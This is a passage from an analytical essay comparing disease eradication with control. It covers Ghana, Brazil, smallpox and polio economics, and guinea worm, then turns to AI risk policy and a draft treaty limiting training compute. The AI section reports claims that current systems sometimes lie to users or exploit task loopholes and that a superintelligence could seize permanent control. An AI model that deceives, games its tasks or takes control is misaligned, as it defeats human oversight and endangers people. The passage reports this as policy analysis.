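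Volunteers did help with family planning. Where they worked alongside nurses and talked to husbands and chiefs, women had about one child fewer on average, a fall of roughly 15 per cent.

### Ghana's national programme

Ghana adopted the Navrongo model as national policy in 1999. By 2008 it had reached only 8 per cent of the population, according to *The child survival impact of the Ghana Essential Health Interventions Program* (Bawah, Awoonor-Williams and colleagues, 2019). An expert panel found that the country had enough trained nurses but that most villages had no health post for them. Districts that moved faster had persuaded villagers to build simple posts themselves, while managers elsewhere did not know how to pay for construction.

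Phillips, Jackson and colleagues (2012) report in *The long-term fertility impact of the Navrongo project in northern Ghana* that managers also neglected the model's work with men and chiefs when they expanded the programme, and that the programme's long-term effect on fertility was negligible.

In 2010 the health service began a second trial, which trained district managers, improved supplies and set up emergency transport for mothers and newborns in four districts. Bawah and colleagues compared changes in mortality there with those in seven neighbouring districts. Deaths in the first month of life fell by about half relative to the neighbours, although the margin of error for that reduction ran from 2 to 72 per cent. The trial had no clear effect on deaths among older children.

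This is almost the reverse of Navrongo, where nurses seemed to help children over two but made no clear difference to infants. The second trial concentrated on newborns and seldom followed children past 40 months, which may explain the contrast. Still, neither trial confirms the other's main result. Both support the idea that better-organised local care can save children in very poor places, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

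### Brazil and Costa Rica

Brazil offers better evidence about a whole country. It wrote the right to health into its constitution, and in 1994 its health ministry started the Family Health Program, which sent teams of health professionals into communities. Municipalities joined in different years, so researchers can compare those that joined earlier with those that joined later.

An early draft by Bhalotra, Rocha and Soares describes the method, which is called an event study. Suppose one town joins in 1998 and a similar town in 2003. Between those years, a national recession or a new vaccine affects both towns, but only the first has the programme. If infant deaths fall in the first town soon after 1998 and in the second soon after 2003, the programme is a more likely cause than anything that happened to the whole country at once.

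*Does Universalization of Health Work?* (Bhalotra, Rocha and Soares, 2019) found large reductions in maternal, foetal and infant deaths. Women also made more prenatal visits and more of them gave birth in hospital, which suggests that the new services caused the improvement. The rise in hospital births also means that the credit does not belong to primary care alone. A later version, *Can Universalization of Health Work?* (2020), describes a system that moved away from specialised hospital care, yet access to hospital services grew along with access to clinics.

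IDP's *What is the impact of the Family Health Program* summarises earlier research by Macinko and colleagues (2006) on the size of the effect. Between 1990 and 2002, Brazil's infant mortality fell from 49.7 to 28.9 per thousand births, while the programme grew from nothing to cover 36 per cent of the population. Each 10-percentage-point increase in coverage was associated with 4.5 per cent lower infant mortality. At that rate, 36 points of coverage would reduce mortality by about 15 per cent, from 49.7 to roughly 42, which is a little over a third of the total fall. Clean water was among the other factors associated with lower mortality.

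A staggered start does not rule out every other explanation. A mayor who brings in the health teams early may also build sewers the same year. From 2003 the Bolsa Família programme paid poor families a monthly allowance if their children had check-ups and vaccinations, so the allowance and the clinics may each have made the other more effective. *Associations between primary healthcare and infant health outcomes*, a study of low-income mothers in Rio de Janeiro, points out that nearly all the Brazilian research uses totals for whole areas. Such totals can show that fewer babies died in a town, but not whether the survivors were the ones the health teams had visited.

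*Evaluating the impact of community‐based health interventions* found that the programme's benefits were largest in the poorest regions and at young ages. Cheap basic care could help most there, so this pattern makes the programme's effect more credible. In 2016, however, child mortality rose, interrupting a 25-year decline, according to *The Determinants of Infant Mortality in Brazil, 2010–2020*.

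Costa Rica's reform had smaller measured effects. It created teams of different health professionals, involved communities and connected local clinics with hospitals. In *Primary health care as a tool to promote equity and sustainability*, Maceira, Peñaloza Quintero and colleagues (2024) cite a quasi-experimental study, one without random assignment, which estimated that the reform reduced infant mortality by 8 per cent and adult mortality by 2 per cent. Its measure of unequal access to care fell from 30 to 22 per cent between 1985 and 2001. Costa Ricans live long lives, so there are fewer early deaths for better clinics to prevent there than in northern Ghana.

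### What comparisons between countries can show

Supporters of primary health care more often point to countries that became healthy while poor, and Cuba is a favourite example. *Integrated primary health care in low- and middle-income countries* recounts that within ten years of the 1959 revolution, the government had reorganised the health service, made care free and brought communities into health planning. By 1975 nearly everyone had access to care, and Cubans' health had improved remarkably. But the same government also expanded education and sanitation and ran targeted programmes against particular diseases, so nobody can tell from Cuba alone how much the clinics achieved.

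In a broader comparison in 2008, thirty years after Alma-Ata, Rohde and colleagues identified 14 countries with a comprehensive primary health care system. Sheikh and Ghaffar (2021) report in *PRIMASYS* that good government outside the health sector was an important help in almost all of them. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the health service. A government that keeps clinics staffed probably also runs decent schools and repairs its wells, and educated mothers with clean water lose fewer children. To separate these causes, researchers would need countries with good clinics and bad government, and there are hardly any.

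Sheikh and Ghaffar add that countries started from such different positions that their health gains are nearly impossible to compare directly. They describe Vietnam as a broad success and Sri Lanka as a qualified one, and note that people have credited these results both to general development and to specific reforms, such as giving districts more control.

Rohde and colleagues gave less sweeping advice than the Declaration. They recommended that each country agree on a package of services, rank them by priority and introduce them in phases. They also recommended good district management and steady investment in village health workers. Walsh and Warren could have accepted most of this advice.

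Some of the best-known claims for primary health care rest on figures that include years before the programmes existed. *Reimagining primary health care* (Acharya, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) credits China's barefoot doctors with helping to cut infant mortality from 200 to 34 per thousand births and raise life expectancy from 35 to 60 years between 1962 and 1982. But the paper itself says the programme began in 1968, and 1962 came just after a catastrophic famine. The paper also cites Ethiopia, where deaths of children under five fell from 203 per thousand births in 1990 to 58 in 2016, but the country's health extension programme started in 2003, halfway through that period. Both programmes may still have saved many lives.

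### Could poor countries afford it?

Phillips and colleagues reported that the Navrongo programme added $1.92 per person a year to a primary care budget of $6.80.

By a rough calculation, moving nurses into villages costs nearly $800 per death prevented. In a population of 1,000, the extra cost is $1,920 a year. With 46 births a year, the rate in Walsh and Warren's model district, a reduction of 53 deaths per thousand births would save between two and three children. Walsh and Warren estimated a median of $700 per death prevented for basic primary health care and $200 to $250 for their selective package, in 1970s dollars, which were worth more than twice as much. After inflation, moving nurses into villages looks cheaper than they expected basic care to be, and not much more expensive than their untested package.

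The calculation uses the more favourable of the two mortality results. With the 2007 figures, the cost per death prevented would be several times higher. The $1.92 paid for an addition to a system that already had trained nurses, and a country without them would have to spend much more. The villagers also contributed labour and building materials and paid for essential drugs.

Ghana could pay the nurses' salaries, but it took nearly a decade to reach 8 per cent of its people because districts lacked the money for buildings. Brazil and Costa Rica are richer, so their success is weak evidence of what the poorest countries can afford.

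### The defence that nobody tried it

Supporters of Alma-Ata often explain disappointing results by saying that governments never put the comprehensive model into practice. There is a good deal of truth in this. The Declaration had no budget, selective care soon drew away international support, and few countries reorganised their health plans. *Integrated primary health care in low- and middle-income countries* adds that donors feared corruption, did not want to lose control of their money and insisted that their own advisers supervise the work. As governments cut public spending during the debt crisis, donors also began sending a growing share of health aid through non-governmental organisations.

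The effects were still visible decades later in one district of Burkina Faso, where health officials counted more than 80 such organisations working on malaria alone. Their work fell short of the integrated public service that the Declaration described. Some told people with fever to go to the nearest health centre, while others sent them to a village health worker. One paid for patients to visit health centres free, which ruined a government scheme that charged them for the same treatment from village workers.

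Lack of money is only part of the explanation. Pence and colleagues argued that international agencies had committed substantial funds to Health for All in Africa, and that the results were poor because nobody understood how to organise the work. Most of their examples, such as the immunization programme and UNICEF's GOBI, were selective programmes, so a supporter of comprehensive care can discount them. The example of Ghana's nurses is harder to dismiss, because the government was paying them to provide general care but had posted them too far from their patients.

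The usual defence of primary health care is almost impossible to refute, because supporters credit the model when health improves, as in Cuba or Costa Rica, and say the government did not really try it when health stagnates. But Cuba's gains are evidence for the model only if Cuba did try it.

Supporters could make the defence testable by saying beforehand what would count as a fair trial. They might specify how near a clinic must be, how much a government must spend on each person, which decisions villagers must control and for how many years. If districts that met these conditions did no better than districts with a short list of cheap interventions, that would be evidence against the comprehensive model. The Navrongo project tested two parts of the model in this way. Moving nurses close to patients probably worked, but relying on volunteers did not. The project did not address land, food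 or water, so it did not test the wider action on causes of illness that Alma-Ata called for.

Advocates of eradication make much the same defence when they blame the malaria campaign's failure on its design. In both cases, a badly executed programme is weak evidence of what a good one could achieve, but it is some evidence of how often governments manage to execute one well. A minister choosing between the two approaches needs to know that too.

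### Access and evidence today

Many countries now have national programmes of village health workers, who often get some pay and have closer links to clinics than Ghana's early volunteers had. In India, a programme that started in 2006 raised first prenatal visits by 17 per cent and births in health facilities by 28 per cent in rural communities, according to Acharya and colleagues. Liberia pays community health assistants to serve people who live more than five kilometres from a health facility.

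Access is still patchy, even in middle-income countries. Maceira and colleagues report that in 2018 people in 30.9 per cent of Mexico's localities had no physical access to basic health services. They also cite an estimate that 40 per cent of people lacked access to health services in Paraguay, which had developed primary care through poorly connected vertical programmes. Acharya and colleagues found limited funding, high worker turnover and weak connections with the rest of the health system in many places.

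Research has not kept up with the number of programmes. Of the 134 documents that Acharya and colleagues reviewed, 62 per cent were narrative reviews, programme descriptions or policy commentaries, and only 16 per cent were original empirical studies. Two were randomized trials. The review selected documents for relevance and did not screen them for quality, so its favourable conclusions rest largely on accounts by people involved in the field. Whitacre and colleagues made the same criticism of the literature on eradication.

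### Stopping an epidemic without a campaign

An infectious disease dies out when each patient passes it to fewer than one other person on average. If a patient would infect R₀ people in a population with no immunity, the share of people who are immune must rise above a threshold:

share immune > 1 − 1/R₀

The herd immunity threshold is 80 per cent for a disease with an R₀ of 5 and over 90 per cent for measles. The share of people who are immune is lower than vaccination coverage, because some vaccinated people remain unprotected.

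In Navrongo, a poor district, at best 52 per cent of one-year-olds had been vaccinated against measles. A dose protects up to 95 per cent of children, so vaccination had made about half of the one-year-olds immune. Coverage was 11 to 15 points higher in the areas with village nurses or volunteers than in the comparison area. That is a worthwhile gain if the project caused it, but records began only in 1996, so some of the gap may predate the project. Even the areas with nurses or volunteers were a long way from stopping measles.

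Polio vaccination, like DTP vaccination, requires several visits, so DTP3 coverage gives a rough idea of what routine services could have achieved without campaigns. Where coverage was below half, as around Purba Champaran in India and Kumbotso in Nigeria, routine services had little chance of stopping polio. Coverage was much higher around Rubavu in Rwanda and Rautahat in Nepal, but both districts also held polio campaigns, so they can't show whether routine vaccination alone would have been enough.

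Smallpox gives more support to the idea that a country can control a disease without a special campaign. Uruguay, Birn's example, controlled it as part of a growing welfare state, though this took more than seventy years. Kenya, Malawi and some other countries eliminated smallpox before they could set up containment programmes, but WHO's plan at the time called for mass vaccination, so the result can't be credited to their clinics alone.

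A country that has stopped transmission of a disease has to go on paying to keep it out for as long as people elsewhere are catching it, however good its clinics are. Travellers were still bringing smallpox into the Soviet Union two decades after transmission there had stopped.

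## When is eradication worth more than control?

Eradication costs more than control at first, but it can end yearly payments for vaccines, surveillance and outbreak teams in every country. Whether it is worth the extra cost depends on how large those payments are, how soon they would stop and how likely the campaign is to succeed.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that eradicating a disease would save the world S dollars a year, counting both the cost of control and the harm the disease does. People usually value a saving next year slightly less than the same saving today, and economists express the difference as a discount rate, r. At a rate of 5 per cent, $105 next year is worth $100 now. On the same basis, a saving of S every year for ever is worth S/r today, so $1 million a year is worth $20 million. If a campaign costs C and has a probability p of succeeding, then:

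expected net gain ≈ pS/r − C

The campaign breaks even when p equals rC/S, where p is the probability of success, r is the annual discount rate, C is the campaign's cost, and S is the yearly savings if it succeeds. Even a small chance of success can justify a campaign if the yearly savings are large compared with its cost.

This simple form is too generous to eradication. The savings do not begin until the campaign succeeds, which may take decades. Even then, governments have to pay for safeguards such as surveillance and emergency stocks of vaccine. If the savings begin after T years and the safeguards cost M a year, the sum becomes:

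expected net gain ≈ p(S − M) / (r(1 + r)^T) − C

A positive answer isn't enough, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. The calculation also assigns failure a value of zero. A campaign that falls short of zero cases may leave far fewer people ill, as the polio campaign has done so far, or the disease may return and donors may lose faith, as happened after the malaria campaign.

Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, found that when eradication is feasible, the best policy in their model is either eradication or a low vaccination rate, never heavy vaccination that keeps cases low indefinitely. A government that vaccinates nearly enough people to stop a disease already spends most of what stopping it would cost, and must spend it again every year. With a little more effort it could eradicate the disease and end that spending. Because the result assumes that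 eradication is feasible, it doesn't mean that governments are wrong to vaccinate heavily against measles, which they have not found a way to eradicate.

### Smallpox costs and savings

The Center for Global Development reports that the 1967–1979 smallpox campaign cost about $298 million, with endemic countries paying $200 million and international donors $98 million. Estimated savings exceed $1 billion a year. With yearly savings (S) of $1 billion and a discount rate (r) of 5 per cent, the present value of the savings (S/r) is $20 billion, so the campaign would have been worth trying even with a 1.5 per cent chance of success.

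Discounting the savings for delay makes little difference. The first full year without natural transmission of smallpox was 1978, eleven years after the intensified campaign began, so the savings were worth about $12 billion in 1967 and the campaign needed about a 2.5 per cent chance of success to break even. It could therefore have been a good bet even if it came as close to failure as Henderson believed.

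A more serious problem is that smallpox was already declining. Birn points out that national vaccination programmes had been reducing cases and deaths for decades before the campaign. If the burden would have shrunk by 10 per cent a year anyway, the savings from 1978 onwards were worth only about $1.2 billion in 1967, and the campaign needed roughly a one-in-four chance of success to break even. That threshold is too high, because the campaign saved many lives before 1978 and because rich countries would probably have kept vaccinating until smallpox was gone everywhere. The true threshold was probably between 2.5 and 25 per cent.

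The $1 billion figure is rough. India was the only developing country to estimate its economic loss from smallpox, at about $700 million a year in lost output. Other researchers extended that estimate to the rest of the developing world, assuming 1.5 million deaths in 1967. Under this method, a life is worth what the person would have produced, so a poor person's death counts as a small loss.

Comparing deaths avoids this problem and also answers Birn's complaint that the usual calculation leaves out what else the money could have bought. Walsh and Warren estimated that their selective package would prevent a death for $200 to $250. At that price, $298 million would have prevented 1.2 to 1.5 million deaths. Smallpox was killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year when the intensified campaign began, so eradication only had to prevent about one year of deaths at that rate to save more lives than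 the package.

Controlling smallpox harmed some people even in countries without the disease. In 1968 the United States gave 14.2 million smallpox vaccinations to guard against imported cases. More than 8,000 people needed medical attention for complications, four were permanently disabled and nine died.

### Who gained from the end of smallpox?

Birn calls the usual cost-benefit analysis unfair because poor countries paid most of the costs, while rich countries, where routine vaccination was far more expensive, got most of the benefits. Her claim can be checked against the Center for Global Development's figures.

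| | Developing countries | Industrialized countries |
|---|---|---|
| Paid towards the campaign, 1967–1979 | $200 million (endemic countries) | Most of the $98 million from donors |
| Yearly cost of vaccination and patients' care | $30–70 million | About $350 million |
| Yearly output lost through deaths | About $1 billion | Almost none |

The lower figure for developing countries is based on the Center's estimate of what they actually spent on vaccination, about $10 million a year. The higher figure is based on the Center's theoretical estimate of $50 million.

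Birn is right that rich countries benefited most financially. They received more than four-fifths of the savings on vaccination and care, and they recovered the donors' entire contribution in less than four months. Endemic countries needed three to seven years to recover theirs.

But almost all the people dying of smallpox lived in poor countries. When the estimate includes their lost output, developing countries received about three-quarters of the gain. Birn's objection therefore shows that rich countries should have paid more, but not that India or Ethiopia would have been better off without the campaign. Their savings on vaccination and care alone eventually exceeded what they had paid.

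Rich countries could have corrected the imbalance after smallpox was eradicated. Mahler called eradication a cost-benefit success story "if there ever was one", but thought the story would be complete only if governments reinvested the savings in world health. He reminded member states that owed WHO money that the end of smallpox had already repaid all their contributions since 1948, with interest. According to Birn, they were not persuaded, and development aid stagnated through the 1980s.

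### Why eradication depends on the weakest country

In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett explained why governments may fail to finish an eradication campaign that would benefit all of them. Eradication requires every country to eliminate the disease, so a campaign's success depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. Barrett suggested that for polio this might be the state of Kano in northern Nigeria.

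Suppose ten countries have the same disease, and each can eliminate it for $30 million. A country that does so while others still have the disease has fewer people fall ill but must keep vaccinating, so it gains only $10 million. Once all ten have eliminated it, they can stop vaccinating, and each gains $50 million.

A government that expects the other nine to finish will pay $30 million to gain $50 million. If it expects even one to fail, it would be paying $30 million to gain $10 million, so it has no reason to start. The ten governments might all succeed or all do nothing, depending on what they expect of one another. In this case they only need to coordinate, for example by agreeing on a date and reporting their progress.

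Now suppose that the tenth country is at war and elimination there would cost $80 million. Even after every other country had eliminated the disease, its government would lose $30 million by doing the same. The other nine would together gain $360 million, so they could cover its loss, but each would prefer one of the others to pay. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett used a model combining epidemiology, economics and game theory to show that coordination will not always be enough, even when the worldwide benefits exceed the costs. He concluded that eradication generally needs strong international institutions.

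The example suggests that the countries that benefit should pay to eliminate the last cases, including countries that have been free of the disease for decades. A review of the economic literature, *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (2015), supports part of this argument. It found that eradication is a good investment for some diseases, but that a country's incentives do not always match the global interest. It also warned that the most efficient way to eliminate a disease may not put the poorest people first.

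Money can solve the problem only where a government or local leaders are willing to let vaccinators in. Kano's difficulties in 2004 came largely from the boycott of the polio vaccine, which donors could not end by paying for more doses. Nigeria eventually stopped wild polio, and WHO certified its African region free of the indigenous wild virus in 2020.

### The 2006 proposal to settle for controlling polio

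In 2006, Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner asked in *Science* whether polio eradication was realistic. Arita had run the smallpox programme after Henderson, and Fenner had chaired the commission that certified its success, so their doubts were hard to dismiss as hostility to eradication. They proposed aiming instead for effective control, keeping polio at a low level as part of general immunization.

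Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied in *The Lancet* in 2007 with a model of polio control over 20 years. Relying on routine immunization alone would cost more than $3.5 billion and might leave about 200,000 people paralysed every year in low-income countries. Holding polio to about 1,500 cases a year would cost around $10 billion, because countries would have to keep running vaccination campaigns. Eradication, if technically achievable, would cost less in total than control and leave fewer people paralysed, even if finishing it cost several billion dollars more than expected.

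Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens also described how a campaign's success could undermine its funding. As cases fall, the cost of preventing each remaining case appears to rise, and donors may cut funding because they think the money would do more good elsewhere. Immunity then falls, the disease returns and the campaign has to start again from a worse position, so the total cost is higher than if donors had kept funding the campaign steadily.

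Their model gives strong reason to doubt that control can be both cheap and effective, and it is consistent with Barrett and Hoel's more abstract result. But Arita and his co-authors mainly doubted that eradication could succeed, and a comparison that assumes it can succeed doesn't address that doubt. If the campaign fails, the world pays for the attempt and then for control.

Arita, Nakane and Fenner were too pessimistic about India and Nigeria, two of the four countries where polio was still endemic in 2006. India had its last wild polio cases in 2011, and Nigeria has stopped the wild virus too. But they were right to doubt that the end was near. Polio spending had reached almost $10 billion by 2010, according to Birn, and twenty years after the article in *Science* the wild virus still paralyses children in the other two countries, Pakistan and Afghanistan.

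### Polio in 2026

The latest available counts already exceed the total for 2025.

| Wild polio cases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 (to 25 October) |
| Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 11 (to 1 December) |
| Total | 99 | 52 | At least 53 |

ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) reports the Afghan figure and those for earlier years, citing a WHO bulletin. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) gives Pakistan's latest count. Most infected people have no symptoms, so health workers also test sewage. In one week in March, WHO (2026) reported 27 new samples containing the wild virus, 20 of them from Afghanistan.

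Pakistan's cases have fallen steeply while Afghanistan's have doubled in a year. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) attributes the rise to the Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination in the autumn of 2024. Afghanistan had only two cases in 2022 and six in 2023. The ban very probably made it harder to reach children, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because cases fell slightly in the first full year after it.

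The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO, UNICEF, the Gates Foundation and others, has tried to work around the ban. In Afghanistan, it plans to set up a vaccination site for every five households and offer gifts or services that might draw parents there. Its plan also lists obstacles that more money cannot remove, including weak commitment from officials in the south and a ban on female community workers.

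The campaign has missed every deadline so far, starting with 2000. In 2024 its leaders postponed the end of wild polio from 2026 to 2027 and the end of vaccine-derived polio to 2029, as Arab News reported. VaccineNation puts the cost of the strategy at $6.9 billion for 2022–2029, up from $4.8 billion for the original 2022–2026 period. Afghanistan and Pakistan then aimed to stop transmission by June 2026, but missed that target too. Arab News' *Japan announces $4.3 million grant for Pakistan’s anti-polio campaign* (2026) gives Pakistan's new target as the end of 2027. Certification has to come after transmission stops, so GPEI will probably have to move its own date again.

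Delay is expensive even when the annual budget stays the same. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, savings that begin in 2027 are worth about a quarter as much as the same savings beginning in 2000.

### Vaccine-derived polio and the costs after eradication

The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live viruses. Vaccinated children can pass them on, which usually does no harm and may spread immunity. But where few children are immune, a vaccine virus can keep circulating for months and gradually regain the ability to paralyse. If this causes an outbreak, health authorities have to run another campaign to stop it, often using oral vaccine again.

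Ending polio therefore also means ending use of the oral vaccine, which countries have already tried with one type of the virus. Wild type 2 polio had disappeared, so in 2016 they removed that type from the oral vaccine used in routine immunization. Children born afterwards had less protection against vaccine-derived type 2 viruses still spreading, and many outbreaks followed.

Polio outbreaks continue in Africa. *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026) reports that 22 African countries held 55 polio vaccination rounds between January and September 2026 and reached more than 168 million children. Independent assessors confirmed the end of type 2 outbreaks in five countries, including Ghana and Uganda. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no money for the further rounds it needed against type 2, and health workers detected a type 1 virus in Madagascar after an earlier outbreak there had ended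 in 2025.

These outbreaks show why M, the yearly cost of safeguards, is likely to be much higher for polio than for smallpox. According to fundsforNGOs (2026), the plan for the years after eradication has three goals:

- withdraw oral vaccine and maintain strong routine immunization
- keep up surveillance and the ability to respond to outbreaks
- secure polioviruses in laboratories and vaccine factories

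Eradicating smallpox saved so much money partly because countries could stop vaccinating. After polio is eradicated, they will have to keep vaccinating for years with injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot cause outbreaks, so the savings will come mainly from preventing paralysis and ending mass campaigns.

### Who will pay for the last cases of polio?

Donors are cutting polio funds just as the campaign asks for more time. GPEI planned to spend $786 million in 2026, 30 per cent less than the $1.132 billion in its earlier budget. Rigby (2025) reports a further funding gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029. The News names the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom among the governments that have cut aid, although American support for polio was not yet settled at the time. In October, *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026) described a British decision to end direct funding for GPEI.

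Barrett's argument makes these decisions easy to understand. Britain will receive the whole benefit without paying if other donors complete eradication, and its contribution would have achieved less than it hoped if they fail. But every other donor can reason the same way about its own contribution.

GPEI has protected its work on the wild virus from the worst of the cuts. Funding for Afghanistan and Pakistan fell by 18 per cent, less than the overall budget did, so the rest of the programme must have lost a larger share of its funding. The unfunded vaccination rounds in the Democratic Republic of the Congo may be one result.

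The campaign's value lies in the cases it prevents, and much of its 2026 budget goes on vaccine-derived outbreaks. Dividing that budget by the number of wild cases, which gives almost $15 million per case, is therefore misleading. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens feared that this comparison would lead donors to stop too early.

A better calculation includes only future costs and benefits, because nobody can recover the billions already spent. Suppose GPEI spends $786 million a year for four more years and then has an even chance of ending polio. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the campaign breaks even if eradication saves about $340 million a year after paying for safeguards. If the campaign takes eight years, eradication must save about $750 million a year. Both figures are somewhat too high, because control would also cost money during those years.

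Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens's estimate implies that holding polio to 1,500 cases a year would cost at least $500 million annually. On that basis, four more years of trying to eradicate it would probably be worth paying for. Eight years would be a closer call, depending on how much one values preventing paralysis. The estimate is nearly twenty years old and the even chance is only an assumption, but the calculation still shows how quickly repeated delays weaken the case for continuing.

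It also leaves out the danger to health workers. Attackers in Pakistan have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards since the 1990s, according to The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025*. In the first four days of November 2026, gunmen killed two police officers on their way to guard a vaccination team and kidnapped five polio workers, IANS reports. Some militants claim that the vaccine is part of a Western plot to sterilize Muslim children.

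Foreign money may reinforce that suspicion. The campaign's independent monitoring board has warned of a perception that polio eradication is something "the West wants", according to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*. The board proposed giving health ministers from the region responsibility for stopping the wild virus in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Barrett's argument implies that rich countries would benefit from paying to eliminate the last cases, but they may get better results if regional governments visibly lead the work.

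### Guinea worm

Guinea worm is a useful comparison because there is no vaccine against it. People catch it by drinking pond water that contains water fleas carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges slowly through the skin, usually on the leg. It seldom kills, but the pain can keep a farmer from working for weeks. Patients often bathe the wound in a pond to relieve the burning, and the worm then releases new larvae into the water.

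Village workers can break this cycle with simple measures. They give families cloth filters for their drinking water, keep patients out of ponds, treat the water with a chemical that kills the fleas, and report every case. The eradication effort began in 1986, and former smallpox staff joined it. Birn notes that the Carter Center, an American charity, ran it from Atlanta, and that the World Health Assembly endorsed it only in 1991. Human cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024.

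The economics of eradicating guinea worm differ from those of smallpox and polio. Rich countries never vaccinated against guinea worm, so eradicating it will save them nothing, and the campaign has had to rely more on charity than on donors' self-interest. But safeguards after eradication should cost little, because there is no live vaccine to withdraw and no laboratory stocks of a virus to guard. Much of the benefit also does not depend on eradication, since a water filter protects the family that uses it even if people in the next country still have the disease.

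But the Guinea worm campaign has also missed its deadlines. The original target was 1995, and the current one is 2030. In 2012, health workers in Chad discovered that dogs were carrying the worm. Health workers in Africa now find several hundred infected animals a year, most of them dogs. Villagers in Chad have had to tether infected dogs to keep them away from ponds, which nobody had planned for when the campaign began.

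## Targeted and systemic strategies against AI risk

Eradication campaigns try to end an existing disease whose victims they can count. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly trying to prevent disasters that have not happened yet, and they must decide where to put their effort while disagreeing about which disasters are likely. A targeted strategy aims to prevent or end one specified danger. A systemic strategy strengthens the institutions and defences that protect against many dangers, including unforeseen ones.

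The philosopher Nick Beckstead made much the same distinction in 2013, between targeted and broad ways of shaping the far future. A targeted effort helps in a specific scenario that its supporters have in mind. A broad effort, such as better education or government, may help in many scenarios, though nobody can predict exactly how.

The health dispute's terms "horizontal" and "vertical" can mislead when applied to AI. In AI law, "horizontal" rules apply to AI in every sector, as the European Union's AI Act does, while "vertical" rules cover one sector, such as medical devices. A horizontal law can still address a single danger, so it isn't necessarily part of a systemic strategy.

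### The case for preventing superintelligence

The most ambitious targeted proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building it with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Later that year, MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty to stop anyone from doing so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reason as follows:

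1. Developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read the system's goals from these numbers or set its goals by hand.
2. Present systems sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent this.
3. AI systems may soon do much of the research that improves AI. They could then go from human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years.
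4. A superintelligent system whose goals conflicted with human survival could take control permanently, so people would get no second attempt.

The team puts superintelligence first because they think humanity would probably survive the other harms they expect from AI, including wars, mass unemployment and new biological weapons.

They offer these steps as reasons for concern and do not claim to prove them. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The survey shows that the worry is common among people who know the technology, but their estimates could be wrong. Even a real 10 per cent risk justifies a burdensome treaty only if the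 treaty would reduce that risk.

### What the draft agreement would prohibit

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would let people keep using existing AI systems but stop developers from training much more powerful ones. They would have preferred to limit what new systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. The agreement therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can check by monitoring the chips.

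| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it; only listed methods allowed |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of existing systems with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
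| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times that many operations. The limit on chips would affect few private owners because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

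Under the agreement, each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters of AI chips and bring them into declared facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters through sales records, power use and whistleblowers. The United States and China would each hold a veto over the body that ran the agreement. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that had not joined, and if sanctions failed, they could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project.

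The ban on research is the most controversial part, and a short calculation explains it. Better methods have been cutting the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If a system takes N₀ operations to train today, then after t years an equally capable one takes:

N(t) = N₀ / 3ᵗ

At that rate, the number of operations needed to train a system of a given capability falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only a week to perform 10²². The owner of a small undeclared cluster could then train in a week a system as capable as the largest the agreement now permits. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, eventually to what a home computer can perform, or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

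The halt might last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of AI systems' goals. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement and propose starting with milder measures to build trust.

Part of the design may already be out of date. In 2025 the MIRI team thought running existing systems did little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In November 2026, METR, a research group in Berkeley, found that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said AI was speeding up its research, though it was hard to say by how much. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. If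 that changes, inspectors will also have to monitor what people do with existing systems, which the team considers more invasive.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise of the draft agreement. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI at a similar pace, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences, which would give people time to correct failures. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

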